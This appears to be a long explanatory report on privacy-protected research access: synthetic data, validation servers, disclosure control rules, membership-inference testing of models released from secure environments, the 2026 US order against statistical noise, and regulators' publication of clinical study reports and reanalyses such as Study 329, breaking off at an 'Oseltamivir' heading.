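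How good the artificial data must be depends on what researchers use them for. To catch a misspelt variable, the data need only the correct column names and formats, and the values can be random. To test whether a program can handle the real file, they also need the same missing values, odd codes and rare categories. *dsSynthetic* (2022) describes artificial data for DataSHIELD users, who otherwise struggle to write and debug code for records they can't see. Choosing a model or guessing a variable's range requires much better artificial data, which must also reproduce how the variables relate to each other.

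Tax returns are especially difficult to imitate because total income has to equal the sum of wages, interest and everything else, and complicated rules determine the tax due from that total. A very faithful copy may also reveal something about the people whose records it imitates, so the artificial file needs its own privacy check. However good the file is, researchers can't be sure that a pattern in it is real until they run their program on the actual records.

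### The two tax projects in 2026

The Urban Institute's validation server is still a prototype. The team finished the second version in early 2024 and tested it on public data that stood in for tax records. According to the timetable in Tyagi's *Communicating Quality While Building a Privacy-Preserving Validation Server* (2024), the team will move the server to a secure test site by 2026 and work on a third version until 2029. The artificial tax file that researchers would use with the server is also unfinished. O'Hara and colleagues report that by January 2026, existing users of IRS research files were testing a trial version for the 2015 tax year.

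A validation server may be closer to its first run on real tax records. The IRS had suspended its research programme for lack of staff (Johnson, *Losing The SOI Joint Statistical Research Program Would Harm Tax Administration*), but it is now taking applications for 2026. The IRS lists a proposal to pilot a validation server in a study of a tax credit for retirement saving. The proposal appeared to be under review in October 2026.

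The Secure Query System, which Georgetown and Yale universities are developing with the IRS, is simpler because its clients don't submit code. A community college that wants to know what its former students earn would send the IRS an encrypted list of them through Georgetown. IRS staff would match the list to tax records, return a standard table and destroy the list. The table can include the number of people who filed a return and the average and quartiles of their wages. State wage records, which many agencies use now, leave out people who have moved to another state or work for themselves.

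Snoke's 2026 talk *The Secure Query System* describes a system that releases no statistic based on fewer than 20 records. The system also adds noise, because a client could otherwise send a list of 19 people whose earnings it already knew and one whose earnings it wanted to find out. It adds more noise when a client requests more statistics, and it gives clients confidence intervals that allow for the noise.

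Panavas and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that no government body had yet deployed an interactive query system with this kind of mathematical protection. Snoke announced that the Secure Query System would go live within a couple of weeks, and advised others to start with simple products. The system offers counts, averages, variances and quartiles but no regressions, which noise affected most in the tests by Barrientos and colleagues.

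## Checking results before they leave

At most secure research environments, staff read a researcher's tables and regressions before releasing them, rather than protecting the results with automatic noise. UK Biobank's platform lacked this output checking in April 2026. The staff use statistical disclosure control, the rules and methods that stop published statistics from revealing facts about a person or firm.

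A table without names can still reveal such facts. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) gives the example of a neighbourhood with only one Asian woman over 75. If a table breaks down poverty by race, sex and age, anyone who knows she lives there can look up whether she is poor. An approximate figure can also do harm, and the U.S. Census Bureau counts it as a disclosure if someone can estimate a person's income closely enough.

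### Small counts, subtraction and dominant firms

The simplest rule sets a minimum number of people or firms behind each figure. Suppose the minimum is 10, and a table shows how many patients in each of four towns have a rare disease: 3, 18, 24 and 55. The figure of 3 fails the rule. Neighbours may be able to work out who the three patients are, and if another table gives their average income, any two of them could share their incomes and calculate the third's.

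If the table leaves the 3 blank but gives the total of 100, a reader can work out the missing number by subtracting the others from the total. The checker therefore has to hide a second number, such as the 18, even though it passes the rule. Readers then learn only that the two towns have 21 patients between them.

Two figures that each pass the checks can still reveal one person's data when one is subtracted from the other. Statisticians call this differencing, and it can happen when two tables cover nested areas. If a district's 25 dentists earn $5 million in total and the 24 outside one village earn $4.8 million, the village's only dentist earns $200,000.

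Researchers can do this by accident. An economist might report average sales of $10 million for 400 firms, then drop one unusual firm and report an average of $9 million for the other 399. The totals are $4,000 million and $3,591 million, so the dropped firm sold $409 million. The Census Bureau calls the leftover group an implicit sample and requires it to pass the same tests as any other sample. Rounding both averages to the nearest million would protect the firm much better, because a reader could then conclude only that it sold between about $10 million and $809 million.

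Business figures need a further rule, because one firm can account for most of a total. Suppose three cement makers in a county have sales of $70 million, $25 million and $5 million, for a total of $100 million. The second firm can subtract its own $25 million and conclude that its largest rival sold at most $75 million, which is about 7 percent above the true figure. A total fails what the Census Bureau calls the p-percent rule if the second-largest contributor can use that total to estimate the largest contribution to within p percent. If p is 10, the checker withholds the cement total.

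The second firm's estimate is too high by exactly the amount that the smaller firms sold. If x is the largest contribution and R is the sum of all contributions except the two largest, the total therefore fails when

R < (p/100) × x

Here R is 5, which is less than 10 percent of 70, so the total fails this test. If the firms had instead sold 70, 20 and 10, R would be 10 and the total would pass. The number of firms makes no difference. If fifty small firms shared the last $5 million, the total would meet a minimum count of 10 but would still expose the largest firm.

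The values of 10 in these examples are only illustrations. The Census Bureau keeps some of its settings secret, presumably because anyone who knew the exact percentage could use it to narrow down the figures the Bureau withholds.

### How the Census Bureau clears a result

To take a result out of one of the Bureau's research centres, a researcher submits the result, a memo that explains it and the sample behind it, and supporting statistics that let the checker apply the rules. These statistics include the number of people or firms in every sample, even the implicit ones. For business data, they also show how much the largest firms contribute.

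Under the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), the centre's administrator reviews the request first and passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer, who can approve it or take it to the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board. After approval, the Bureau sends the researcher the files electronically. If the paperwork is incomplete, the Bureau rejects the request and the researcher has to submit another.

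Large requests go to the board, and the Bureau counts everything a project has already released, so a researcher can't avoid the board by splitting a request into small ones. The Bureau also strongly discourages researchers from taking out results they don't intend to publish. Each additional table makes more subtractions possible and takes up staff time.

Projects have to focus on statistical models and keep tables small. A regression coefficient summarises a whole sample, whereas a detailed table divides it into cells that may contain very few people. Researchers still cannot release some model output, such as a plot of residuals, in which each dot represents one person or firm.

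Researchers often have to add random noise to results that reveal something about an area with fewer people than the least populous state. Disclosure officers help design the noise for each case, and the board has to approve it, which can make the wait much longer.

The Bureau estimates that reviewing typical output takes at least six weeks, and it won't hurry a decision for a conference. Reviewing programs without results usually takes at least a week. If a project combines several agencies' data, each agency must review every result, even those that don't use its data.

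Researchers who need only the sign and statistical significance of an estimate can use a faster route. They could report that a training scheme raised wages and that the effect was statistically significant, but not how large it was. This is often enough for an early talk or a robustness check. It also leaves researchers free to change their sample later, because without the sizes of the estimates, nobody can subtract one result from another to learn about the people added or dropped.

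### Rules, judgement and software

A fixed threshold is quick to apply and treats every researcher alike, but it can be too strict or too lax. It can block a count of 3 left-handed people in an anonymous national sample, which probably exposes nobody, and allow a count of 50 that shows every worker at a named factory failed a drug test. A trained checker who knows what the numbers describe can catch both mistakes, but this takes longer, and two checkers may disagree.

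The Census Bureau combines the two. According to one of its 2019 papers, the board makes sure that standard techniques have been used and discusses whether each product carries additional risks.

There is little public evidence on how well either approach works. UK Biobank estimated that manually checking results from its platform, which had over 28,000 users, would need more than 80 full-time staff. No secure environment seems to have published how often its checkers release something they should have stopped, or stop something harmless. A fairly cheap test would be to give several checkers the same set of results, some with planted problems, and compare their decisions.

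Software can do some of the routine checking. ACRO, a free package described in *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022), works alongside the statistical commands researchers already use. When a researcher produces a table or a regression, ACRO tests it for disclosure risks and reports the outcome. The researcher can then merge a small cell with its neighbour before asking for release. SACRO, the wider toolkit, adds a viewer for the staff who decide whether to release the results.

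Earlier automatic tools applied rules to each result separately and couldn't deal with differencing, where the risk comes from combining results. SACRO is only semi-automatic, so a person can still look for such combinations. Nobody seems to have published how much staff time SACRO saves or how many errors it prevents, so it is too early to treat the tool as a replacement for human checkers.

### When the result is an AI model

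Some researchers want to take a trained AI model away with them, such as one that predicts from hospital records which patients will soon be readmitted. A minimum count is little use for checking a model, because a model can contain millions of numbers, each of which may depend on thousands of patients, and no checker can read them as they would a table.

A model may still reveal whose records it was trained on, because it often fits those records better than new ones. Someone who knows a neighbour's medical details could enter them and see how confident the prediction is. Unusually high confidence would suggest that the neighbour's record was in the training data. If everyone in that data had HIV, the neighbour's inclusion would reveal their diagnosis. Attackers may also try to reconstruct facts they don't already know about individuals.

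*Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* describes two ways personal data can end up in a model. A researcher may train the model for too long on too few records, so that its numbers correspond closely to individual patients. A dishonest researcher may hide data in it. In either case the model may count as personal data, and data protection law would then apply to anyone who holds a copy.

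Secure environments can avoid the problem by refusing to release models, but then other scientists can't reproduce the work, as *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out. In 2023 few of these environments supported model training. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) attributes this partly to a lack of practical guidance on what was safe to release.

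*GRAIMatter* (Jefferson, Cole and colleagues, 2022) describes a British project of the same name that aimed to test tools for finding identifiable information in models, examine the legal and ethical controls, and recommend how secure environments should handle requests to export a model.

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, software for the technical part. One half extends common types of model and assesses whether the researcher's training settings are likely to cause leaks. The other half attacks the finished model. In a typical attack, the tester takes some records that the model was trained on and some that it wasn't, and tries to use the model's answers to tell which are which. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a tester who is right 90 percent of the time has shown that the model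 is leaking.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than passing a minimum count. It shows that the attacks in the software failed, but someone may invent a better attack after the model is public, when nobody can recall every copy.

*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets out a framework that starts long before a researcher asks to export a model. Its 28 statements cover six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each statement assigns a task to a responsible party, such as the researcher or the operator of the secure environment, and ranks it as something they must, should or could do. Checkers sort projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would cause, so a low-risk model needs less work than one trained on psychiatric records.

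The framework also includes attack tests before release and options for models that are too risky to hand over freely. The researcher could train the model with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record, or users could accept a licence that restricts how they use the model. The secure environment could also keep the model and let outsiders send it questions. This gives the environment's operators more control, but they have to run the service for as long as people need the model.

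### The American order against noise

Adding noise lets a statistical office publish figures that it might otherwise have to withhold. In June 2026 the American government stopped the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to their official statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) requires both agencies to prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail. They may withhold a figure only if the law rules out coarsening or if coarsening would make the statistics much less accurate or useful.

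The order doesn't list every technique it bans. Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a non-profit that works on government data, writes in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) that Census Bureau leaders explained their interpretation of the order at a conference in August.

| Method | Example | Status in official statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Publish an age of 63 as "60 to 69" | Preferred |
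| Suppression | Leave a cell blank | Last resort |
| Random noise | Publish a count of 14 as 12 or 15 | Banned |
| Swapping | Exchange the records of similar households in different areas | Banned |
| Artificial records | Replace sensitive answers with invented ones | Banned as the final protection; allowed for testing code |
| Probabilistic rounding | Round 14 to 10 or 15 at random | Needs approval for each product; not available for the 2030 census |

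The order itself doesn't exempt research. The exemption comes from the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), which explains that the Bureau doesn't regard every paper using its data as its own publication. Outside researchers in the research centres may still use noise if they include a disclaimer that the views are their own. Bureau employees may do the same in conference talks, journal articles and working papers. An economist may therefore have to add noise to a result about a small county even though the Bureau is not allowed to add any to its own table about that county.

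Supporters of the order argue that noise makes official figures less accurate and harder to trust. A reader can see that a cell is blank or that an age band is wide, but can't see how far noise has moved a particular number. Before the order, early tests of the noise planned for the 2020 census had alarmed many data users. Alabama sued to stop it, but the case was later dropped and states drew their voting districts with the noisy data. Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in the figures, but didn't respond when NPR asked for examples.

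Critics reply that removing noise won't make the figures perfectly accurate. The Bureau still has a legal duty of confidentiality, so it must remove detail instead. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from an association of data users, argues that the order will lead to less privacy, less usable public data, or both. Coarsening also changes numbers. For example, rounding 14 to the nearest 10 gives an error of 4, whereas noise might change it by only 1 or 2. John Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy, expects most political mapmakers to find the 2030 redistricting data unusable without noise.

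The safety of the older methods is also disputed. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that the order moves the Bureau closer to its standards for the 1980 census. The Bureau has since shown in simulated attacks that those standards are insufficient. An attacker can combine many published tables to solve for the individual records behind them, then match those records to names. Modern computers make this far easier than it was in 1980.

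The two sides also disagree about who should decide. Michael Hawes, a Census Bureau statistician, told the August conference that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is "inherently a policy decision". Hart agrees, and adds that the Bureau used to present its choice of epsilon, the setting that controls the noise in differential privacy, as a technical matter when it was a choice about acceptable risk. But Jarosz and colleagues report that several members of the audience objected that the order forbids a method as well as setting a priority. This objection seems right. Officials could have told the Bureau to accept less noise, or to meet a target for accuracy, and let the statisticians work out the best way to do it.

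So far the damage looks smaller than critics feared. The Bureau had delayed the one-year survey results indefinitely, but released them on 29 October, after The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, had urged the Commerce Department to resolve the problem. CTData compared a sample of tables with those from the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that detail had disappeared.

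However, those results mostly cover areas with at least 65,000 residents, where individuals are hardest to identify. The five-year results cover much smaller places, and the Census Bureau (2026) now aims to publish them in January 2027. They will also be a weak test, because four of their five years of data will have the old protection. The five-year release for 2029 will be the first to comply fully with the order.

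### Could a checker block an unwelcome finding?

Anyone who decides which results may leave a secure room could use that power to protect the agency from embarrassment. Such abuse would be hard to detect at the Census Bureau. Researchers can't tell outsiders what an uncleared result shows, so they can't easily appeal to the press or colleagues. They also may not be allowed to reveal the threshold their result failed.

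The Bureau also refuses results that fall outside the approved topic. This rule is reasonable, because the law permits access only for approved work, but it applies whether or not a figure identifies anyone. An economist studying wages who found signs of serious errors in the census would have to ask the Bureau to approve the new topic before publishing the finding.

Several features of the process limit checkers to judging confidentiality. The results of the tests for small counts and dominant firms don't depend on whether a finding is flattering, and the memo and supporting statistics provide a written record. The people who write the rules are also partly separate from those who apply them. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Methods Handbook* explains that a policy committee sets the rules and the board checks that researchers have followed them. The standard disclaimer on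 each paper limits the Bureau's review to access, use and disclosure and states that the views are the authors' own, so the Bureau can release a paper without agreeing with it.

These limits are weakest where checkers have the most discretion, as in the design of noise for small areas or the board's discussion of additional risks. Delay can also have some of the same effect as a refusal, since a result released months late may miss the debate it was meant to inform. Vivli, the clinical trial platform, publishes the requests that companies refuse and the companies' reasons. A statistical office couldn't describe a blocked result in the same way without risking the disclosure it was trying to prevent, but it could publish how many results it blocks and under which rule. It could also let a sworn statistician from outside the agency review the cases that researchers dispute.

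## Trial reports that regulators publish

Vivli publishes companies' refusals to share trial data but can't overrule them. Drug regulators don't need to ask for clinical study reports, because a company has to file them to get the licence it needs to sell a new medicine. The European Union and Canada now publish many of these reports. Readers have to accept terms of use, but they don't need a research proposal, a panel's approval or a contract negotiated by university lawyers.

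### What the European Medicines Agency publishes

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for sale throughout the EU. Under its Policy 0070, it publishes the clinical part of a company's application. EMA's *Clinical data publication* lists the documents: an overview in which the company discusses its evidence, a longer factual summary, and a report on each study. The study reports come with the protocol, a sample of the form used to record each patient's results, and a description of the statistical methods. Readers can then check whether the company analysed the trial as it had planned. The policy also covers applications that fail or that the company withdraws.

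The company prepares the public version. EMA invites it to start during the assessment, and the two agree on a list of documents. Within 30 days of the opinion from EMA's expert committee, the company must submit a copy marked with the redactions it wants. EMA reviews these for up to 84 days, the company revises the files, and EMA puts them online. *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024) gives a deadline of 120 days after the committee's opinion.

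Labelled boxes mark the redactions, blue for personal data and black for commercial information. Anyone with an EMA account can read the files on screen or download them, subject to the terms of use.

### Protecting the patients

In its guidance, EMA asks companies to consider who might try to identify a patient. It could be an organisation with money to gain, a journalist interested in one well-known participant, or someone who wants to embarrass the company by naming any participant. An acquaintance might also recognise a patient by chance.

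The guidance measures the risk for each patient as 1 divided by the number of participants who share the same identifying details. If a trial has four Portuguese men in their eighties, someone who knows that a neighbour is one of them has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the right record, a risk of 0.25. If the company changes "Portugal" to "southern Europe" and the age to "over 70", the group might grow to 16, and the risk would fall to about 0.06. EMA recommends a maximum of 0.09, or about 1 in 11. This limit applies to the most exposed patient rather than the average one, because EMA can't control what readers do with a public file.

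Companies may choose a different limit if they justify it, or rate the risk as high, medium or low without calculating it. According to EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026), 40 of that year's 92 sets of documents used only these ratings. EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’* (2025) stresses that assessing the risk is the preferred approach because it preserves more useful detail.

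Companies might delete too much, especially from the case narratives, which describe what happened to individual patients who suffered serious harm. These narratives are among the most useful pages for studying a drug's safety, so EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025) tells companies to anonymise them rather than routinely remove them. EMA comments on each company's approach and expects a response, but doesn't formally endorse the result.

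### Commercially confidential information

EMA defines commercially confidential information as anything in the reports that is not already public and whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. The company must justify each proposed redaction separately. EMA discourages companies from blacking out a whole table when only one figure is sensitive.

EMA refuses to let companies hide information that is already public, such as a study design the company has described elsewhere. It also rejects redactions of methods that aren't innovative, of details readers need to understand the rest of the report, and any redaction the company hasn't properly justified. Canada's rules give clearer examples of what a company may hide. It may hide the description of a laboratory test that only the manufacturer uses, but not the test's results. It may also hide data on a use for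 which it hasn't yet sought approval, because the data could alert competitors to its plans.

EMA has accepted very few commercial redactions. ICON's *Preparing for EMA policy 0070* (2024) reports that these redactions affected 134 of 1.3 million pages, or 0.01 percent, in the policy's first year. But this figure excludes the blue boxes, which may remove more of what researchers want. It also excludes secrets that companies never put in their reports. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* relays advice from an official at the drug company Janssen that leaving such information out is the safest way to protect it.

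EMA publishes the company's report on how it anonymised the files, but not the agency's own conclusions on commercial redactions, so a reader can't find out why a passage was blacked out.

### Five years of suspension

EMA adopted the policy in October 2014 and published the first reports two years later. In the first year of publication, it released 54 sets of documents on 50 medicines. It suspended publication in December 2018, when Britain's departure from the EU forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam. The pandemic prolonged the suspension, although EMA resumed publication for COVID-19 medicines in 2020.

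Publication for medicines with new active substances resumed in September 2023. EMA planned to widen the scope from April 2025, and the change took effect with the committee's opinions that May. Publication now covers applications to extend an existing medicine to a new disease or form, and all new applications except those for generics and similar copies. *EMA Clinical Data Publication Policy to Cover All New Marketing Authorization Applications* (Castle, Blaney and Dirkzwager, 2024) explains that EMA left out the copies because their applications contain little clinical data and few people had read them.

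In 2025 EMA published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures, totalling more than 2.4 million pages. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* describes this as in line with the previous year. Fernández López (2024), in *Legacy procedures*, counted more than 1,800 procedures that the policy covered but EMA had not published. At the 2025 rate, EMA would need almost 20 years to publish them, even if it published nothing new.

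EMA therefore proposed to publish the older files only on request, under the EU's general procedure for access to documents. EMA closed 475 requests under that procedure in 2025 and had not started on another 421, a backlog of more than ten months at that rate. Someone who needs a report on a medicine approved in 2019 may still wait a long time.

The policy was also supposed to have a second phase, in which EMA would publish individual participant data "at a later stage", according to a legal commentary on EMA's 2017 guidance co-written by Eftychia Sideri. EMA still publishes only reports. Its 2025 expansion, which it calls "Step 2", added more types of application but not the underlying datasets. The reports do contain some lists of individual patients' results, which companies mostly have to anonymise rather than remove. A researcher who wants to rerun the whole analysis still has to apply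 to the company or to a platform such as Vivli.

### Who asks for the files

EMA reports that use of its clinical data website rose in 2024 and was stable in 2025, but this doesn't show who the readers are. Its figures for documents that people request individually are more informative, although they cover all the documents the agency holds, not just trial reports.

| Who asked in 2025 | Requests | Share of pages released |
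|---|---|---|
| Drug companies | 336 | 33% |
| Universities and research institutes | 137 | 10% |
| Consultants | 86 | 23% |
| Lawyers | 65 | 9% |
| Patients and consumers | 47 | 5% |
| Healthcare professionals | 29 | 15% |
| Media | 11 | 2% |
| Others | 21 | 3% |

Drug companies and consultants thus received more than half of the pages. This partly supports companies' complaint that disclosure helps their competitors. But any advantage isn't necessarily unfair, since a company that learns from a rival's failed trial may avoid repeating it on new patients, which is one of EMA's stated aims. The number of requests is also a poor measure of public benefit, because one independent team that uses the files to recheck a widely prescribed drug can affect many patients.

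### Canada and the United States

Canada gave publication a firmer legal basis. A 2014 law allowed the government to specify when business information stops being confidential. Under the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations (Public Release of Clinical Information)* (2019), clinical trial information stops being confidential when the regulator, Health Canada, makes its final decision, whether or not it approves the medicine. Health Canada may then publish the information without the company's consent.

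The examples above come from two exceptions in the regulations, which cover trial information that the company didn't use to support its application and descriptions of tests that only the company uses. Health Canada hides this information only if it also meets the legal definition of confidential business information. Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* (2019) explains that the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that disclosure must threaten a material financial loss to the company or a material gain to its competitors. This test is stricter than EMA's. However, some academics and health professionals objected to the first exception, saying that EMA's policy has no equivalent and that the exception could hamper independent research.

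| | EMA | Health Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for routine publication | The agency's own policy | National regulations |
| Products | Medicines | Medicines and higher-risk medical devices |
| Older files | On request | On request |
| Test for commercial secrecy | Disclosure may undermine a legitimate economic interest | One of two exceptions, plus a material financial effect |
| Full records of individual patients | Not published | Not published |
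| Target | 120 days after the committee's opinion | 120 days after the process starts |

Drug companies objected to the release of older files. Health Canada replied that without those files the public would have no clinical data on the vast majority of medicines Canadians may be using. Some respondents also warned that outsiders might reanalyse the data badly and promote drugs for unapproved uses. Health Canada answered that such work would face the same peer review and criticism as any other research. This answer is reasonable for journal papers, but it doesn't cover claims that people make elsewhere.

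Health Canada withholds full patient records because anonymising them would take a lot of work and remove much of their research value. EMA's second phase would presumably face the same difficulty. Health Canada's terms of use forbid users from trying to identify patients or using the files in an application to sell a medicine anywhere in the world.

When Canada adopted its rules, the United States relied more on requests. According to the Canada Gazette, the Food and Drug Administration released information from past applications under the Freedom of Information Act. It had also published some redacted study reports and was running a pilot programme for clinical data summaries.

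### Are study reports trade secrets?

Several companies have asked the EU's courts to stop EMA from releasing their documents. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided two of these cases in January 2020. In one, PTC Therapeutics wanted to keep secret a study report on Translarna, its drug for a muscle-wasting disease. A competitor had requested the report, according to the law firm Fieldfisher. In the other, MSD Animal Health and a related company objected to the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

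The companies argued that the law should presume such reports to be entirely confidential. They also claimed that disclosure would harm their commercial interests and, if it happened while EU law still barred generic manufacturers from using their data, would interfere with later decisions on generic medicines. Advocate General Hogan, who advised the Court, had issued an opinion that surprised many observers. Bore (2020), in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*, reports that the judges disagreed with it and upheld EMA's decisions.

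*The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) summarises the reasoning. An agency may presume that a type of document is confidential, but it doesn't have to. EMA was entitled to examine each report and redact only certain passages. A company that wants more redacted must identify the passages and explain how releasing them would cause specific, foreseeable harm. A general warning that rivals might misuse the data is not enough. The company must also explain this before the agency decides, so PTC and MSD could not rely on witness statements they produced afterwards. Any future decision on generic medicines would be separate from the one EMA had already made.

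The Court left open the possibility that study reports contain trade secrets, but it put the burden on the company to show where they are. The judgments concerned documents that someone had requested under the EU's access law, but EMA tries to apply the same standards when it publishes under Policy 0070.

Before Canada's 2019 regulations took effect, a researcher went to court to obtain trial information from Health Canada, which had to hand it over without imposing confidentiality restrictions (Bereskin & Parr, *Health Canada Ordered to Release Clinical Trial Information to Researcher*).

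Companies continue to sue EMA to limit disclosure, and others sue it to obtain more. In December 2025 Biohaven asked the EU's General Court to keep EMA's entire report on Biohaven's withdrawn application secret while a patent dispute continued. A challenge to EMA's redactions of documents on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine mostly failed in November 2025, and the applicant has appealed.

### What licensing makes possible

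Companies take part in YODA and Vivli voluntarily and can leave if they dislike the rules. To avoid Policy 0070, a company would have to give up selling new medicines throughout the EU. EMA also publishes the files from withdrawn applications, although it may delay publication if the company is applying again.

Disclosure also adds fairly little work, since the company has to write the reports for the regulator anyway. Health Canada estimates that it costs companies nothing, because they don't have to propose redactions. That estimate is too low, because most companies will prefer to pay someone to go through the files rather than let Health Canada decide alone what is secret.

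Companies can still delay publication. If a company asks a court to suspend EMA's decision on a disputed redaction, EMA first publishes the version the company wants and replaces it if the company loses. EMA can also cause delay itself, as it did during its long suspension of publication, when it had the power to publish but gave its staff other priorities.

A regulator gets only what the licence application contains. EMA can't publish an independent trial that nobody submitted to it, and Policy 0070 doesn't cover medicines that only national regulators have approved. If companies leave commercial secrets out of their reports, the regulator's reviewers won't see them there either. The regulator can limit such omissions by demanding whatever it needs to judge the medicine, which the company must provide to get the licence.

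## What independent access to trial data has produced

It is hard to find out how people use the trial reports that regulators publish. The platforms that share patient records count requests, approvals and papers, so their results are easier to measure.

### How much researchers use the data

Early use of the data-sharing platforms was low. Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016) summarises a study by Ann Marie Navar and colleagues of CSDR, YODA and a smaller scheme for Bristol Myers Squibb's trials. The three listed 3,255 trials, but researchers had requested only 505 of them, or 15.5 percent. Their 234 proposals had led to 113 signed agreements and one published paper. Few papers could have appeared by then, because the oldest platform had opened less than three years earlier. Eric Peterson, the institute's director, blamed the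 low use on a failure to publicise the platforms.

CSDR publishes the fullest step-by-step figures, which run to April 2024.

| Step | Proposals | Share of the previous step | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 757 | | 100% |
| Met the initial requirements | 593 | 78% | 78% |
| Won the panel's approval | 484 | 82% | 64% |
| Signed an agreement | 384 | 79% | 51% |
| Had data available | 374 | 97% | 49% |
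| Led to a publication | 129 | 34% | 17% |

Sixty-four projects that the panel had approved ended at the contract stage. The researchers withdrew in 43 cases, stopped replying in 17, and rejected the terms in four. The biggest drop comes after researchers get the data, but 162 teams still had access in 2024 and some will have published since.

YODA's Joseph Ross told Clinical Leader that many early users treated the trial data as an "extra" project and often didn't complete their analysis. YODA now checks every year whether each team is still working on its analysis.

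Researchers who compared six platforms around 2021 found low publication rates elsewhere too. Four of the platforms listed 1,201 requests in total and had approved 586. Of the approved requests, 95 (16 percent) had led to a paper in a peer-reviewed journal, and another 42 had produced something less formal, such as a conference abstract.

The share of approved projects that led to a paper was 17 percent in the 2021 comparison and has since risen, at least at YODA. *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* counts 215 papers from 166 projects by January 2026. YODA had approved 431 proposals by January 2025, so at most 39 percent of its approved projects had led to a paper.

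Vivli has grown fastest. Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022) reported about 621 requests and 342 approvals. By October 2026, Vivli had more than tripled its approvals and counted 646 papers. Dividing papers by approvals would exaggerate the success rate, because one project can produce several papers. Vivli also counts 5,566 studies accessed, equal to 64 percent of the number it lists. That share would be far higher than the one Navar's team found in 2016, but Vivli may have counted popular trials more than once.

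Researchers may use data more when access is easier. Project Data Sphere, a cancer platform with lighter entry requirements, held 72 trials when a published account reported that more than 1,400 researchers had used it over 6,500 times. These figures aren't directly comparable with CSDR's, because logging in takes much less commitment than writing a proposal, but they suggest that the application process puts off people who only want to look.

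### What researchers wanted to know

By mid-2019, data from CSDR and YODA had led to 88 papers. In 49 of them, researchers used existing trial data to study a new question, such as which patients respond best to a drug. Another 30 pooled data from several trials, which makes it easier to detect rare harms or effects in small groups of patients. Six were about statistical methods, and only three rechecked an original result.

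Few requests for trial data have aimed to validate a trial's main finding. This was the aim of five of the 113 projects in Navar's count and about four of the 586 approved requests in the 2021 comparison.

Pooling is even more common among researchers who don't need a platform to get data. Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues, in *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials*, looked at 294 Johnson & Johnson trials listed on YODA and found 1,699 later papers that used the patient records, 77 percent of them pooled analyses. The original investigators wrote 69 percent of the papers, which leaves 530 by other people. YODA's own count at about the same date was 157, so most of those 530 papers probably used data obtained another way, for example by working with the company.

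Academic careers offer little reward for checking someone else's result. *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* found that people who reuse data mainly want new insights, and suggests that this is because universities value innovation above reproducibility. Funding is also short, and 68 percent of the projects in Navar's count had no direct funding. Trial investigators are also less willing to share data for a reanalysis. In one survey, 97 percent were willing to share data for a pooled analysis, but only 73 percent for a reanalysis.

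A thorough check may also require the forms that doctors filled in for each patient, in addition to the dataset. The company has already classified each side effect by the time a trial's records reach a platform, and a researcher needs the forms to question those classifications.

### Paroxetine in adolescents

Study 329 compared the antidepressant paroxetine with the older drug imipramine and a placebo in 275 adolescents with major depression. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, ran the trial. According to Doshi (2015), the original 2001 paper called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective".

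New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, and the settlement required the company to publish its internal report on Study 329. In 2013 researchers launched RIAT, an initiative that asks sponsors to correct misreported trials and encourages outsiders to republish them if the sponsors don't. A team that included the psychiatrists Jon Jureidini and David Healy took on Study 329.

The team sent GSK its analysis plan in October 2013, and GSK approved it five weeks later. The team then worked on the patient records through GSK's remote system. It also obtained 77,000 pages of the doctors' forms, but checking them took so much work that it did so for only 34 percent of the participants (Zarin and Tse, 2016, *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*).

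*Restoring Study 329* (2015) reversed the original conclusion, finding that neither drug worked better than the placebo. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data* attributes the difference to the original authors' choice of outcomes. According to the BMJ, the 2001 paper had reported 265 adverse events with paroxetine, while the new team found 481. Among the 93 patients who took the drug, the count of suicidal or self-injuring events was 5 in the original paper and 11 in the reanalysis.

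The reanalysis appeared in September 2015, about two years after the team announced its plans and 14 years after the original paper. Peer review took a year and seven drafts, according to *Study 329*, a post on Healy's website. The protocol and the company's report were enough to show that the outcomes had changed, but counting the suicidal events again required the doctors' forms.

### Oseltamivir

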